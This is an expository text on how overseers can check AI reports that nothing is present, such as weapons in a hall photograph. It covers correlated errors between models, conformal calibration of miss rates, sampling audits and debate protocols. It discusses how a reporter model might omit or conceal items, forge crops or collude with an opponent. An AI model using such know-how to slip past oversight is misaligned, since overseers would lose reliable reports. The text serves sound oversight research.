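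Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is easier to translate into joint misses. It builds on *error consistency*,

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share that independent models with the same accuracies would produce. If two searches each miss 10% of weapons, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Working backwards, the joint miss rate is

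1% + 9% · k

so it runs from 1% when *k* is 0 to 10% when *k* is 1. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to take account of which wrong option each model chooses and how confident it is. Applying it to 130 language models, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. If that also holds for images, better searchers would miss less individually but gain less from a partner. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tests were text only.

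In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) asked 17 vision-language models from eight families more than 37,000 questions about pictures. On the largest set of questions, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. He calculated that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

When two models have the same error rate, this correlation equals *k*, so Bugaud's figures give a rough idea of what they would mean in the hall. Two searches that each miss 10% of weapons would jointly miss about 7% if they came from the same family and 5.8% if they didn't. After two reports of "none" from different families, the chance of a weapon would fall from 10% to about 0.6%. That is better than the 1.1% for a single search, but much worse than the 0.1% that independence would give. The actual figure for weapons could be quite different,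 because these were general questions about pictures, and errors in the answer key make models look wrong together when they are right. (Cancers that nobody could have seen have the same effect in the mammography data.)

Bugaud and others also find that majority voting among models helps little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. This matters less in a search, because an overseer can check a single find. If 14 models report "no weapon" and one returns a crop of a pistol, the overseer can look at the crop instead of counting votes, so a weapon is missed only if every model misses it.

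On Bugaud's largest set, the best model was wrong on 8.2% of the questions, and all 17 models were wrong on 1.1%, so for most of the questions the best model got wrong, at least one of the other 16 was right. But some errors remain however many models one adds. Independent models with these accuracies would almost never all be wrong on the same question. Similarly, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 language models it tested failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions.

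A possible reason is that models tend to ignore the same visual details. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much this changed the probabilities that six models gave to the possible answers. Zhang then ranked the questions for each model by the size of the change and compared the rankings. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, where 0 means no relation. Across three tests, it was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families.

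Zhang also gives examples in which three models were all wrong with more than 99% confidence, and in some of them the models denied that a plainly visible object was there. He selected those examples, so they don't show how common such cases are. A model that ignores a detail may also still answer correctly. On POPE, one model had a higher error rate on the questions least affected by blurring than on those most affected, but on another test it had a lower one.

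None of these studies reports how often two current models both miss an object that is in a picture. To determine the value of a second search, researchers would need that rate for each pair of searchers and each kind of item, measured on items known to be present. Developers could calculate it from existing benchmarks if they published every model's answer to every question, as Goel and colleagues urge. For items too rare to appear in those benchmarks, they could plant examples. The pairs should include those an overseer might use, such as two models from different developers, a general-purpose model and a specialised detector, or a model and a person. If the second searcher finds nine in ten of the weapons that the first one missed, its report of "none" is nearly as informative as one from an independent search. With the correlation that Bugaud measured across families, it would find about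 four in ten.

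## The case for a statistical bound on the miss rate

An overseer who can't be certain about one photograph may still be able to limit how often the reporter gets such photographs wrong. Supporters of statistical bounds accept that no short piece of evidence proves "no weapon present", but they argue that someone who handles thousands of reports needs a known error rate more than a proof of each report. They also argue that statistics can supply that rate however the reporter works internally. Testers can tune the reporter beforehand on photographs whose contents they know, or someone can recheck a random sample of the photographs it declared clear.

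### Setting the threshold

A detector such as SAM 3 reports only candidates that score at or above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer weapons but raises more false alarms. Developers often pick a round number such as 0.5, but the same threshold can produce very different miss rates. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two public detectors on 4,306 images, using the highest box score in each image as the image's score. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

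*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use a model's results on calibration cases to guarantee an error rate for new ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to errors that come in degrees, such as the share of bags missing from a list. Their method needs the following:

- A setting λ that controls how loose the threshold is. For example, the reporter might include every candidate with a score of at least 1 − λ, so that a larger λ gives a longer report.
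- A loss for each calibration image, which measures what the reporter misses at that setting. The loss must never rise as λ increases, and it can't exceed some maximum *B*.
- A target α for the average loss.

Let *n* be the number of calibration images and R̂(λ) their average loss. The testers choose the smallest λ for which

(n · R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. This bound requires *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the new image and the calibration images would not change their joint probability. Random draws from one large pool meet this condition, but photographs that arrive later, from other cameras or other people, may not. The bound also requires the loss at the loosest setting to be at most α.

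Suppose the testers have 999 photographs that each contain a weapon, and a target miss rate of 5%. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1. With *k* misses, the rule becomes (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05, so the testers loosen the threshold until the reporter misses at most 49 of the 999.

This works because the new photograph, which also shows a weapon, brings the total to 1,000 and is equally likely to be any of them. If someone knew all 1,000 scores and picked the strictest threshold at which the reporter misses at most 50, the chance that the new photograph was among the misses would be at most 5%. The testers don't know its score, so they count it as a miss and allow at most 49 in the calibration set. Their threshold is therefore at least as loose as the one chosen with full knowledge. Loosening a threshold never adds misses, so the chance of missing the new weapon is still at most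 5%.

The last step requires that loosening the threshold never increase the loss, and a count of misses meets this requirement. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a loss does not, the true risk could be almost as high as *B*, whatever the target.

In tests, the method came close to its target miss rate of 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, a model that outlines growths in the gut missed 9.87% of their area. With 4,000, a model that lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph missed 9.96% of the kinds present. Both figures are averages over 1,000 random splits of a dataset into calibration and test images. Random splitting guarantees that the two parts are exchangeable, so these results confirm that the arithmetic works but are weak evidence about how the method performs on images from elsewhere.

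### What the average hides

The 5% is an average over the photographs an overseer might receive and the calibration sets the testers might have drawn, not the chance of a miss in this particular photograph. The figure is the same for an easy photograph and for one with a pistol half hidden under a coat. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can guarantee a limit for each image without further assumptions.

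The true miss rate also depends on which photographs happen to be in the calibration set. If the 999 photographs are independent draws and no two scores are equal, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points around 5%. About one calibration set in 20 would give a true miss rate above 6.2%. The rule also works with as few as 19 photographs, provided the reporter misses none of them, but then one set in 20 would give a true miss rate above 14.6%. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% can use a stricter rule, which would allow about 38 misses in 999 photographs instead of 49.

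Differences between kinds of target are harder to deal with. Sandireddy calibrated two fire detectors to miss at most 5% of images with fire or smoke, and on average both met that target. But they raised an alarm for only 91.8% and 91.4% of images with smoke alone. They caught more than 95% of images with fire, which made up for the missed smoke. Sandireddy notes that faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the guarantee was weakest for early warnings. Similarly, a reporter in the hall could miss a fifth of the knives and still meet a 5% target for weapons overall.

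Testers can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of target. An overseer who doesn't know which kind might be present can then use the loosest threshold, which keeps the miss rate for every kind within its limit. This causes more false alarms and requires more calibration photographs, since a 5% limit on the miss rate takes at least 19 examples of each kind and a 1% limit at least 99.

For lists, an average can also hide a few terrible reports. A reporter that misses 5% of the bags on average might miss one bag in 20 in every photograph, or it might list every bag in 95 photographs out of 100 and none in the other five. In the worst tenth of the photographs, the average share of missed bags is 5% in the first case and 50% in the second. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to this kind of worst-case average, which is called the *conditional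 value-at-risk* in finance. Testers can also keep the original rule and change the loss. For the claim "these are all the bags", the natural loss is 1 whenever the list lacks a bag, however many it includes. The target then limits the share of incomplete lists.

### Calibration images with nothing in them

A photograph without a weapon can't produce a miss, so its loss is zero at every threshold. Including such photographs in the calibration set therefore makes the target easier to meet.

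If only 100 of the 999 photographs have a weapon, the rule still allows 49 misses, so the reporter could miss 49% of the weapons and pass. If only 49 have one, a reporter that answered "no weapon" to everything would pass. The guarantee would be true in both cases, because at most 5% of all photographs would contain a missed weapon. But the figure would be low because weapons are rare, so it wouldn't show how well the reporter finds them.

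This is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the usual formulas. When Andéol and colleagues calibrated object detectors, they set the loss to zero for any image without objects. That makes sense for measuring the average loss over a mixed stream of images. For an absence claim, the overseer needs the miss rate when a weapon is present (*m* in the earlier application of Bayes' rule), so every calibration photograph should contain a weapon. Sandireddy's threshold comes only from images with fire or smoke. The table shows the range of results for the two detectors and three ways of combining box scores into an image score. The last column applies Bayes' rule.

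| Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False alarms, as a share of images without fire or smoke | Chance of fire or smoke after no alarm, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8–9.9% | 0.5–1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.2–3.0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.9–1.0% | 6.7–21.9% | 0.1% |

When each image's score was its highest box score, meeting the 5% target required a threshold of about 0.28 for one detector and 0.42 for the other, so no single round number would have suited both.

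### Objects the detector never finds

A guarantee about the boxes a detector draws may not cover the objects it misses. An early example is *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a study of railway signals. It tested three general-purpose detectors on 3,414 frames from films of French railway lines, with the confidence threshold fixed at 0.3. It then calibrated a margin to add around each box so that the enlarged box would cover the whole signal 90% of the time.

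In the first version of their method, this 90% applied only to signals the detector had found. YOLOv5m did best by that measure, since its boxes needed to grow by only about 35% in length and width. But it had the lowest average precision of the three detectors, at 0.23 compared with 0.29 and 0.45. Andéol and colleagues explain that it output few boxes, which were accurate. A detector can thus look better under this kind of guarantee by missing the difficult signals.

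The second version calculated the loss for each whole image as the share of signals that the boxes failed to cover, so an undetected signal counted as a miss. Two of the three detectors could no longer meet the 10% target, however large the margin. They had drawn no box in too many of the frames that contained a signal, so there was nothing to enlarge. After further training on railway images, YOLOv5m met the target, but its boxes had to become about 13 times as wide and as tall. If the 480 by 400 pixel suitcase crop grew by that factor in both dimensions, it would cover two thirds of the hall photograph.

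*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) concludes from this and later work that a guarantee includes objects the detector never found only if the testers calibrate the confidence threshold itself, with a loss that measures recall, or enlarge the boxes until they happen to cover the missed objects. A claim such as "no weapon present" comes with no boxes to enlarge, so for absence claims the testers have to calibrate the threshold.

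Andéol and colleagues' sequential method from 2025 does this. It first calibrates the threshold, then the margins around the remaining boxes and the set of possible labels for each one. But the losses in its main experiments compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects. One of these losses is the shortfall in boxes divided by the number of objects. If the hall contains twelve bags and the reporter returns nine correct boxes and three boxes around shadows, the count is right and the loss is zero, although the reporter missed three bags. The second step partly corrects this, because its loss depends on whether the enlarged boxes cover the real objects.

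Sandireddy's alarm has a related gap. An image counts as detected if any box scores high enough, wherever the box is. If a photograph shows a distant fire and a bright lamp, and the detector marks only the lamp, the alarm goes off and the image isn't counted as a miss. A person who comes to look at the scene may notice the fire, but an overseer who receives only the crop of the lamp would dismiss the alarm and conclude that there is no fire. The right loss for such an overseer is 1 unless at least one reported box is on the target. Taylor and colleagues use a loss of this kind, the share of real objects without a matching box above the threshold.

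### The price in false alarms

The guarantee holds for any detector, even a very bad one. Taylor and colleagues found an example by accident when they re-ran the sequential method. The published code appears to misplace one detector's boxes when it processes several images together. Without that error, the boxes had to grow by a factor of 1.24 on average to meet the target. With the error, on a small subset, the factor was 4.70, close to the published 4.54. The published results still met their target almost exactly, because the calibration had compensated by making the misplaced boxes much larger.

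When the testers calibrate a threshold, a weak detector gives the overseer more false alarms instead of more misses, and the rule doesn't limit how many. Andéol and colleagues say that their method guarantees only recall, and that they generally couldn't make it work for precision, which can rise or fall as the threshold loosens.

In the table above, tightening the miss target from 5% to 1% raised false alarms from at most 3.0% to as much as 21.9%. The increase is steep because the last few fires are very hard to detect. Sandireddy looked at the images one detector had scored lowest and found that it had drawn no boxes on them, even at a confidence of 0.001. They included a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze. Lowering the threshold can't recover a fire that has no score. If more than 1% of the calibration fires were like this, a 1% target would lower the threshold to zero.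 The guarantee would still hold, but the detector would be useless because every image would raise an alarm.

Taylor and colleagues tested a standard detector on road scenes, with a target of missing at most 20% of the objects in an image. On photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second collection, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when its threshold was calibrated on clear days. Recalibrating at night brought the miss rate back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. For comparison, an overseer reading the whole hall photograph would look at 80 tiles.

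Between 11% and 18% of the objects never received a matching box, however loose the threshold, so no threshold could have met a target miss rate below that. These results come from an unfinished project, and a 20% miss rate would be far too high for weapons. But they show that a guarantee can be correct and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a target. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of lung scans that had 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked, and 118 per scan on a set with less agreement among readers.

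Taylor and colleagues would rather let the user choose the price. They use a general form of the rule given earlier for items that a second view doesn't confirm. If an overseer is willing to look at *w* false alarms to avoid one missed object, a candidate that is real with probability *p* is worth keeping if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + w)

An overseer who would look at 99 harmless crops to avoid missing one weapon should see every candidate with at least a 1% chance of being a weapon. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but it doesn't limit the miss rate, though Taylor and colleagues plan to add a limit. It also needs accurate probabilities, and in fog, 17% of the candidates that their model gave a probability of about 9% were real.

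Better detectors raise fewer false alarms at any given target miss rate. Yeh and colleagues build calibration into training, so that the model learns to keep false alarms down at the threshold it will use. They report clearly better average performance on tumour outlining than with calibration after training, at the same guaranteed miss rate.

### Rechecking a sample of the clear reports

The other way to get a bound needs no scores or thresholds, so it also works for a reporter that only writes sentences. The reporter goes through a batch of photographs and declares some of them clear. Somebody then draws a random sample of these, examines each sampled photograph in full, and counts the weapons the reporter missed. Manufacturers use the same method, called *acceptance sampling*, to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts without testing every one.

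Let *N* be the number of photographs reported clear, *D* the unknown number of these that contain a weapon, and *n* the size of the sample. The probability that the sample contains exactly *x* of the *D* follows the *hypergeometric* formula:

P(x) = C(D, x) · C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n)

The chance that a sample contains no misses is C(N − D, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

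Suppose the reporter has cleared 10,000 photographs, and a recheck of 300 finds no weapon. If 98 of the 10,000 contained one, the chance of such a clean sample would be just under 5%. With 97, it would be just over 5%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 97 of the cleared photographs contain a weapon. The 95% describes the method, because a clean sample would come up less than 5% of the time if the true number were 98 or more.

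A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives almost the same answer. When the sample is a small part of the batch and a share *p* of the clear reports are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* reports contains no misses is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean rechecks, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the clear reports are wrong, which could still mean about 100 missed weapons in 10,000 reports. If the recheck turns up one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

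Lowering the limit towards zero requires a much larger sample. The sample has to include about 2,600 of the 10,000 photographs to show that fewer than ten contain a weapon, and 9,500 to show that none does. For the same reason, an overseer needs 76 of the 80 tiles to have a 95% chance of finding a pistol that appears in only one.

Rechecking has an advantage over calibration because the sample comes from the batch the overseer cares about, so the bound doesn't depend on these photographs resembling earlier ones. The overseer has to draw the sample at random, and only after the reporter has committed to its answers. But the result applies only to that batch, and someone needs access to the photographs. For private scans, this could be an auditor inside the hospital who sends out only the count.

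The limit also depends on what share of the missed weapons the rechecker finds. If the rechecker finds 90% of the weapons in cleared photographs, the limit of 1% becomes 1.1%. If the rechecker is a second model that finds only about 40% of them, as Bugaud's correlation suggested, the limit becomes about 2.5%.

Lawyers use the same idea when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a case. After people or software have sorted the files, the lawyers draw a random sample from those marked irrelevant and count the relevant ones in it. This is an *elusion test*, and the share of relevant documents among all those marked irrelevant is the *elusion rate*.

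A low elusion rate doesn't imply high recall, especially when few documents are relevant. Suppose a search of 100,000 emails correctly marks 2,000 as relevant, and an elusion test on 300 of the other 98,000 finds no relevant ones. About 980 relevant emails could still be in the discarded pile, so recall could be as low as 2,000/2,980, or 67%. If the search had found only 200 relevant emails, the same test result would allow recall as low as about 17%.

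If one photograph in 1,000 contains a weapon and the reporter answers "none" to all of them without looking, a sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no errors. An overseer who only wants to know how often "none" is wrong has no reason to object, because it rarely is. But testing whether the reporter would notice a weapon requires photographs that contain one, so the overseer has to return to calibration or planted items.

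Rechecking parts of photographs takes less work, but it gives a much weaker bound. If an overseer rechecks 20 random tiles of the hall and finds no weapon, up to nine of the 80 tiles could still show one at 95% confidence. Spreading the effort over many photographs doesn't help. If the overseer rechecks one random tile in each of 300 photographs and finds no miss, at most about 1% of the tile answers are wrong, but with 80 tiles to a photograph, that allows an average of 0.8 wrong answers per photograph. If each missed pistol fell within a single tile, as many as four photographs in five could contain a pistol that the reporter missed. To bound the miss rate for photographs, the overseer has to recheck whole photographs.

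## The case for an opponent who points to what was left out

Even an accurate bound on the miss rate doesn't identify the photographs in which the reporter missed a weapon. To find them, supporters of *debate* would have the reporter state without proof that there is no weapon, and would reward a second model with access to the same photograph for showing that this is false. They argue for this because proving "no weapon present" takes all 80 tiles, but refuting it takes only one.

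Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on a more general version of this idea, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. It looks promising for absence claims, because an opponent can always refute a false "no weapon present" by pointing to the weapon, which the overseer can check at a glance, though the opponent still has to find it.

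### Name a tile or pass

With the photograph divided into 80 tiles that don't overlap, a debate could follow these rules:

1. The reporter claims that there is no weapon in the hall.
2. The opponent names a tile or passes.
3. If the opponent has named a tile, the overseer opens it.
4. If the tile shows a weapon, the opponent wins and the overseer rejects the claim. Otherwise the reporter wins and the overseer accepts it.

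The last rule puts the burden of proof on the opponent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by contrast, one set of instructions for judging mathematical answers gives the win to "Alice" if her final answer is correct and to "Bob" if it isn't, even though Bob says nothing in the transcript. This makes sense when the judge can check the solution. An overseer without the photograph can't check "no weapon present", so the result has to depend on what the opened tile shows.

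*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a rule close to "name a tile or pass" for puzzles where a model infers a pattern from example grids and produces a new grid. A critic must state officially whether it agrees with the new grid. In one transcript, the critic checks the grid's size, colours and joins, finds no concrete discrepancy, and agrees. The judge then decides whether the critic's verdict was right, taking that verdict only from the official statement, even if later speeches contradict it.

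Irving and colleagues' condition that revealed material can't be a lie applies to both models here. An opponent able to supply a forged crop could defeat every true claim, and a reporter able to supply the tile could replace the pistol with bare floor. The overseer should therefore fetch the tile through trusted software or check a camera signature that survives cropping.

How readily the opponent objects depends on the rewards. Suppose a successful objection earns *g* points, a failed one costs *c*, and passing earns nothing. If the opponent thinks its most suspicious tile shows a weapon with probability *p*, it expects to earn *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* by naming that tile, so it should object if

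p > c / (c + g)

With *g* = 99 and *c* = 1, the opponent should object whenever *p* is above 1%. The overseer can handle this, because 1,000 debates require them to open at most 1,000 tiles, while fully checking 1,000 halls would require opening 80,000.

An overseer who makes mistakes has a bigger problem, because the opponent can also point to harmless tiles that look like weapons. If the overseer would mistake 1% of harmless tiles for weapons, these errors add up as false alarms do in a scan, and an opponent that could predict them would defeat about 55% of all true claims if the errors are independent. In the debates that Irving and colleagues describe, the two sides can keep answering each other, which would help here. If the opponent names a tile with a dark metal shape, the reporter could reply by opening the next tile, which shows an open toolbox.

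### Why the opponent's silence is evidence

In logical notation, the claim that a weapon is present begins with "there is" (∃) and its denial with "for all" (∀):

- Presence: ∃i such that tile *i* shows a weapon.
- Absence: ∀i, tile *i* shows no weapon.

Irving and colleagues use these symbols to compare what a judge can settle with different kinds of help. Let *H* be the judge's verdict on a question *q*, with 1 for "yes". Without help, the judge can settle questions whose answer is *H*(*q*). With one model that looks for evidence *x*, the judge can also settle questions of the form

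∃x H(q, x)

and the suitcase is an example, with the crop as *x*. A second model that replies with *y* extends this to

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that the first model can say something that survives every possible reply.

For "no weapon present", *x* is just the claim, *y* is a tile, and *H* is 1 if that tile shows no weapon. The overseer opens only one of the 80 tiles, the one the opponent names. Because the opponent wants to win, it would name a tile that showed a weapon if there were one. So if the named tile shows no weapon, the others wouldn't either.

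This is why it matters so much who chooses the tile. If a reporter would hide a pistol, the 79 harmless tiles it sends are useless as evidence, but one harmless tile from a capable opponent can be almost as informative as all 80. A pass from that opponent is equally informative. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a game in which each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right.

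A claim that something is the best of its kind is also an absence claim, because it denies that anything better exists. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice answers "Alaska" when asked for the best holiday destination. Bob can refute her by naming one place the judge prefers, without reviewing every place on Earth. If he can't name one, the judge has a reason to believe Alice.

How strongly a pass or a failed objection supports the answer "none" depends on the opponent's ability. The opponent's *hit rate*, *h*, is the probability that it names a tile with a weapon when the reporter has wrongly answered "none". Suppose that the reporter answers "none" whatever is in the hall, so its answer carries no information, and that the overseer always judges the opened tile correctly. By Bayes' rule, a pass or a failed objection is then as informative as "none" from a reporter with a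 miss rate of 1 − *h* and no false alarms. If the chance of a weapon starts at 10%, a pass or a failed objection lowers it to about 0.6% when the hit rate is 95%, lowers it to 5.3% when the hit rate is 50%, and leaves it at 10% when the hit rate is zero.

The main attraction of debate is that the overseer no longer has to trust the reporter at all. This matters because a reporter's test record may not apply when the reporter chooses to leave something out. The overseer does have to trust the opponent to point out an omission when it can.

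Economists have studied a similar situation, in which interested parties try to influence a decision-maker by providing verifiable information. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between the parties is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge. In a debate over one claim with one winner, the interests are completely opposed, unless the two models collude.

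### Refuting a list or a count

If the reporter lists nine bags and claims there are no others, the opponent can refute that claim by pointing to a crop of the image that shows a tenth. The overseer opens the crop, compares it with the nine on the list, and sees that it shows a different bag.

A count without pointers is harder to refute. Suppose the reporter claims there are 12 people in the hall. If there are only 11, the opponent can't point to the person who isn't there, so it would have to prove an absence itself.

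Irving and colleagues describe a protocol that deals with both overcounts and undercounts. In their example, Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue until only one number is left. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether the last number is prime.

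To use this protocol for people, the debaters need a rule for anyone on the border between two tiles. They could assign each person to the tile containing that person's highest visible pixel, or the leftmost of these if several are equally high. Every pixel lies in exactly one tile, so each person is counted exactly once. When the overseer opens the last tile, the software should also show a margin around it, so that people cut off by the border are still recognisable. The overseer then counts only the people whose highest pixel is inside the tile.

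Suppose the hall contains 13 people, and the reporter claims 12 because it has missed someone in the sixth row and seventh column, which is tile 57. The debate might go like this:

| Area in dispute | Tiles | Reporter's count | How the reporter splits it | Part the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hall | 80 | 12 | 7 in columns 1–5, 5 in columns 6–10 | Columns 6–10 |
| Columns 6–10 | 40 | 5 | 1 in rows 1–4, 4 in rows 5–8 | Rows 5–8 |
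| Rows 5–8 of those columns | 20 | 4 | 2 in rows 5–6, 2 in rows 7–8 | Rows 5–6 |
| Rows 5–6 | 10 | 2 | 1 in row 5, 1 in row 6 | Row 6 |
| Tiles 56–60 | 5 | 1 | 0 in tiles 56–57, 1 in tiles 58–60 | Tiles 56–57 |
| Tiles 56–57 | 2 | 0 | 0 in each | Tile 57 |

The overseer opens tile 57, sees one person where the reporter claimed none, and rejects the count. If the reporter had claimed 14 people, the debate would have ended at a tile with fewer people than the reporter said. An honest reporter with the right total can give the right number for every part, so it wins whichever part the opponent disputes. With 80 tiles, the overseer checks at most seven splits and one tile.

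The method also works for recordings. To check a claim that four vehicles passed a gate overnight, the debaters could repeatedly split the night's recording in half and count each vehicle when its front crosses a line.

With just 80 tiles, the reporter could write down the number of people in every tile at the start instead of using halving. Software could add the numbers up, and the opponent could go straight to a wrong one. This also prevents the reporter from adjusting its later answers to the opponent's choices. Halving is more useful when there are too many cells to list, as in Irving and colleagues' example with primes.

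Both methods can miss errors that cancel out. A reporter that misses one person and mistakes a coat stand for a person can still give the right total. An honest opponent couldn't refute a correct total, but it could refute an exhaustive listing or a table of counts for each tile.

### How much the overseer has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much work a debate leaves for the judge, regardless of the debate's length. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the fewest bits the judge has to read, from the input and the debaters' statements together, in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict.

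One of their upper bounds uses a circuit that computes the function from gates with two inputs each. If the longest path through the circuit has *D* gates, the debate query complexity is at most

D + 1

In the hall, let each input be 1 if the tile shows a weapon. Seven layers of two-input OR gates can combine up to 2⁷ = 128 inputs, which is enough for the 80 tiles. The opponent claims that the final output is 1, so at least one input to the last gate must be 1, and it says which. It repeats this for each earlier gate and reaches a tile after at most seven choices. The overseer reads the choices and checks the tile, which takes at most eight queries. An opponent that wants to pass can name any tile, since a harmless one doesn't change the result. Without an opponent, the overseer needs to check all 80 tiles.

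In circuits that also contain AND gates, the debater who says the output is 1 chooses at OR gates, and the debater who says it is 0 chooses at AND gates.

No debate could use many fewer than eight queries. A judge who makes ℓ one-bit queries, and lets each answer decide where to look next, has at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places to look. All 80 tiles must be among them, because a pistol in a tile the judge could never look at would not affect the verdict. Since 2⁶ − 1 is 63, the judge needs at least seven queries. In general, a function that depends on all of its *n* inputs requires at least log₂ *n* queries. Allowing the judge to choose queries at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only three.

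Seven of the eight queries just identify the tile, so the overseer looks at only one piece of the photograph. Larger inputs add few queries. The three-hour call with 540 clips would require at most 11, and the sky image with about 15,000 tiles at most 15.

These figures assume all-powerful debaters, so an honest opponent always knows which tile contains the pistol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters have limited computing power.

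### How hard it is for the opponent

An opponent that doesn't know where the error is can still challenge something at random. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show how likely this is to succeed.

In their set-up, Alice breaks a claim into *n* sub-claims and says which are true, and she and Bob have agreed on a rule for combining the answers into a conclusion. A set of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse the conclusion. If her conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting those answers would give the true conclusion. Bob wins if he challenges one of these sub-claims, but he doesn't know which block they form.

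Bob can give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t_i* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ:

ρ = min (t₁ + … + t_n), where the weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1

If Bob challenges each sub-claim *i* with probability *t_i*/ρ, where the *t_i* are the weights that achieve this minimum, he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever block contains Alice's errors.

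The usual definition gives weights to blocks instead of sub-claims and maximizes their sum, subject to the condition that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) calls the minimum above the *fractional certificate complexity* and notes that the two problems are duals, so they have the same answer. An ordinary certificate, such as the set of all 80 harmless tiles, is a solution to the minimization problem with every weight equal to 0 or 1.

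Li and colleagues illustrate this with a research claim that a judge will accept if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can give each of these 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total weight ρ of 66/17, or about 3.9. With the same two-thirds majority among a large number of papers, ρ is 4. A single random challenge therefore exposes a false claim about a quarter of the time, and a few repetitions will usually expose it. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one error would reverse the conclusion, and ρ rises to 50.

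"No weapon present" is worse still. The sub-claims are that tile 1 is clear, that tile 2 is clear, and so on, and the conclusion is true only if all of them are. One wrong answer reverses it, so each tile is a sensitive block on its own and needs a weight of at least 1. Giving every tile a weight of exactly 1 is enough. The weights then add up to *n*, so

ρ = n

and Bob's best strategy is to pick every tile with equal probability. If the reporter has missed one pistol, he finds it with probability 1/*n*, which is 1.25% in the hall. He would need 239 independent random picks for a 95% chance of finding it, or 76 if he never picked the same tile twice.

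Halving the photograph doesn't help an opponent that has to guess. To find the person in tile 57, it would have to guess the right half six times in a row, which has a probability of 1/64.

Better rules can't remove this difficulty. If a claim breaks into sub-claims over *d* levels, each with a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker may be wrong with probability at most ε, Li and colleagues prove that it has to ask at least

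(1 − 2ε) · ρ^d

questions of the person whose judgement settles the sub-claims. For 80 tiles, one level and an error rate of 5%, this is 72. The bound applies to the questions that an honest opponent and the judge ask between them, so it doesn't matter how they divide the work.

Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob win by showing that ρ is above a limit both sides know in advance. They think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. But for the hall, any limit below 80 would make the reporter lose even when there is no weapon, and a limit of 80 would leave Bob with his 1.25% chance. The sensitivity comes from the claim itself, since a single pistol makes it false.

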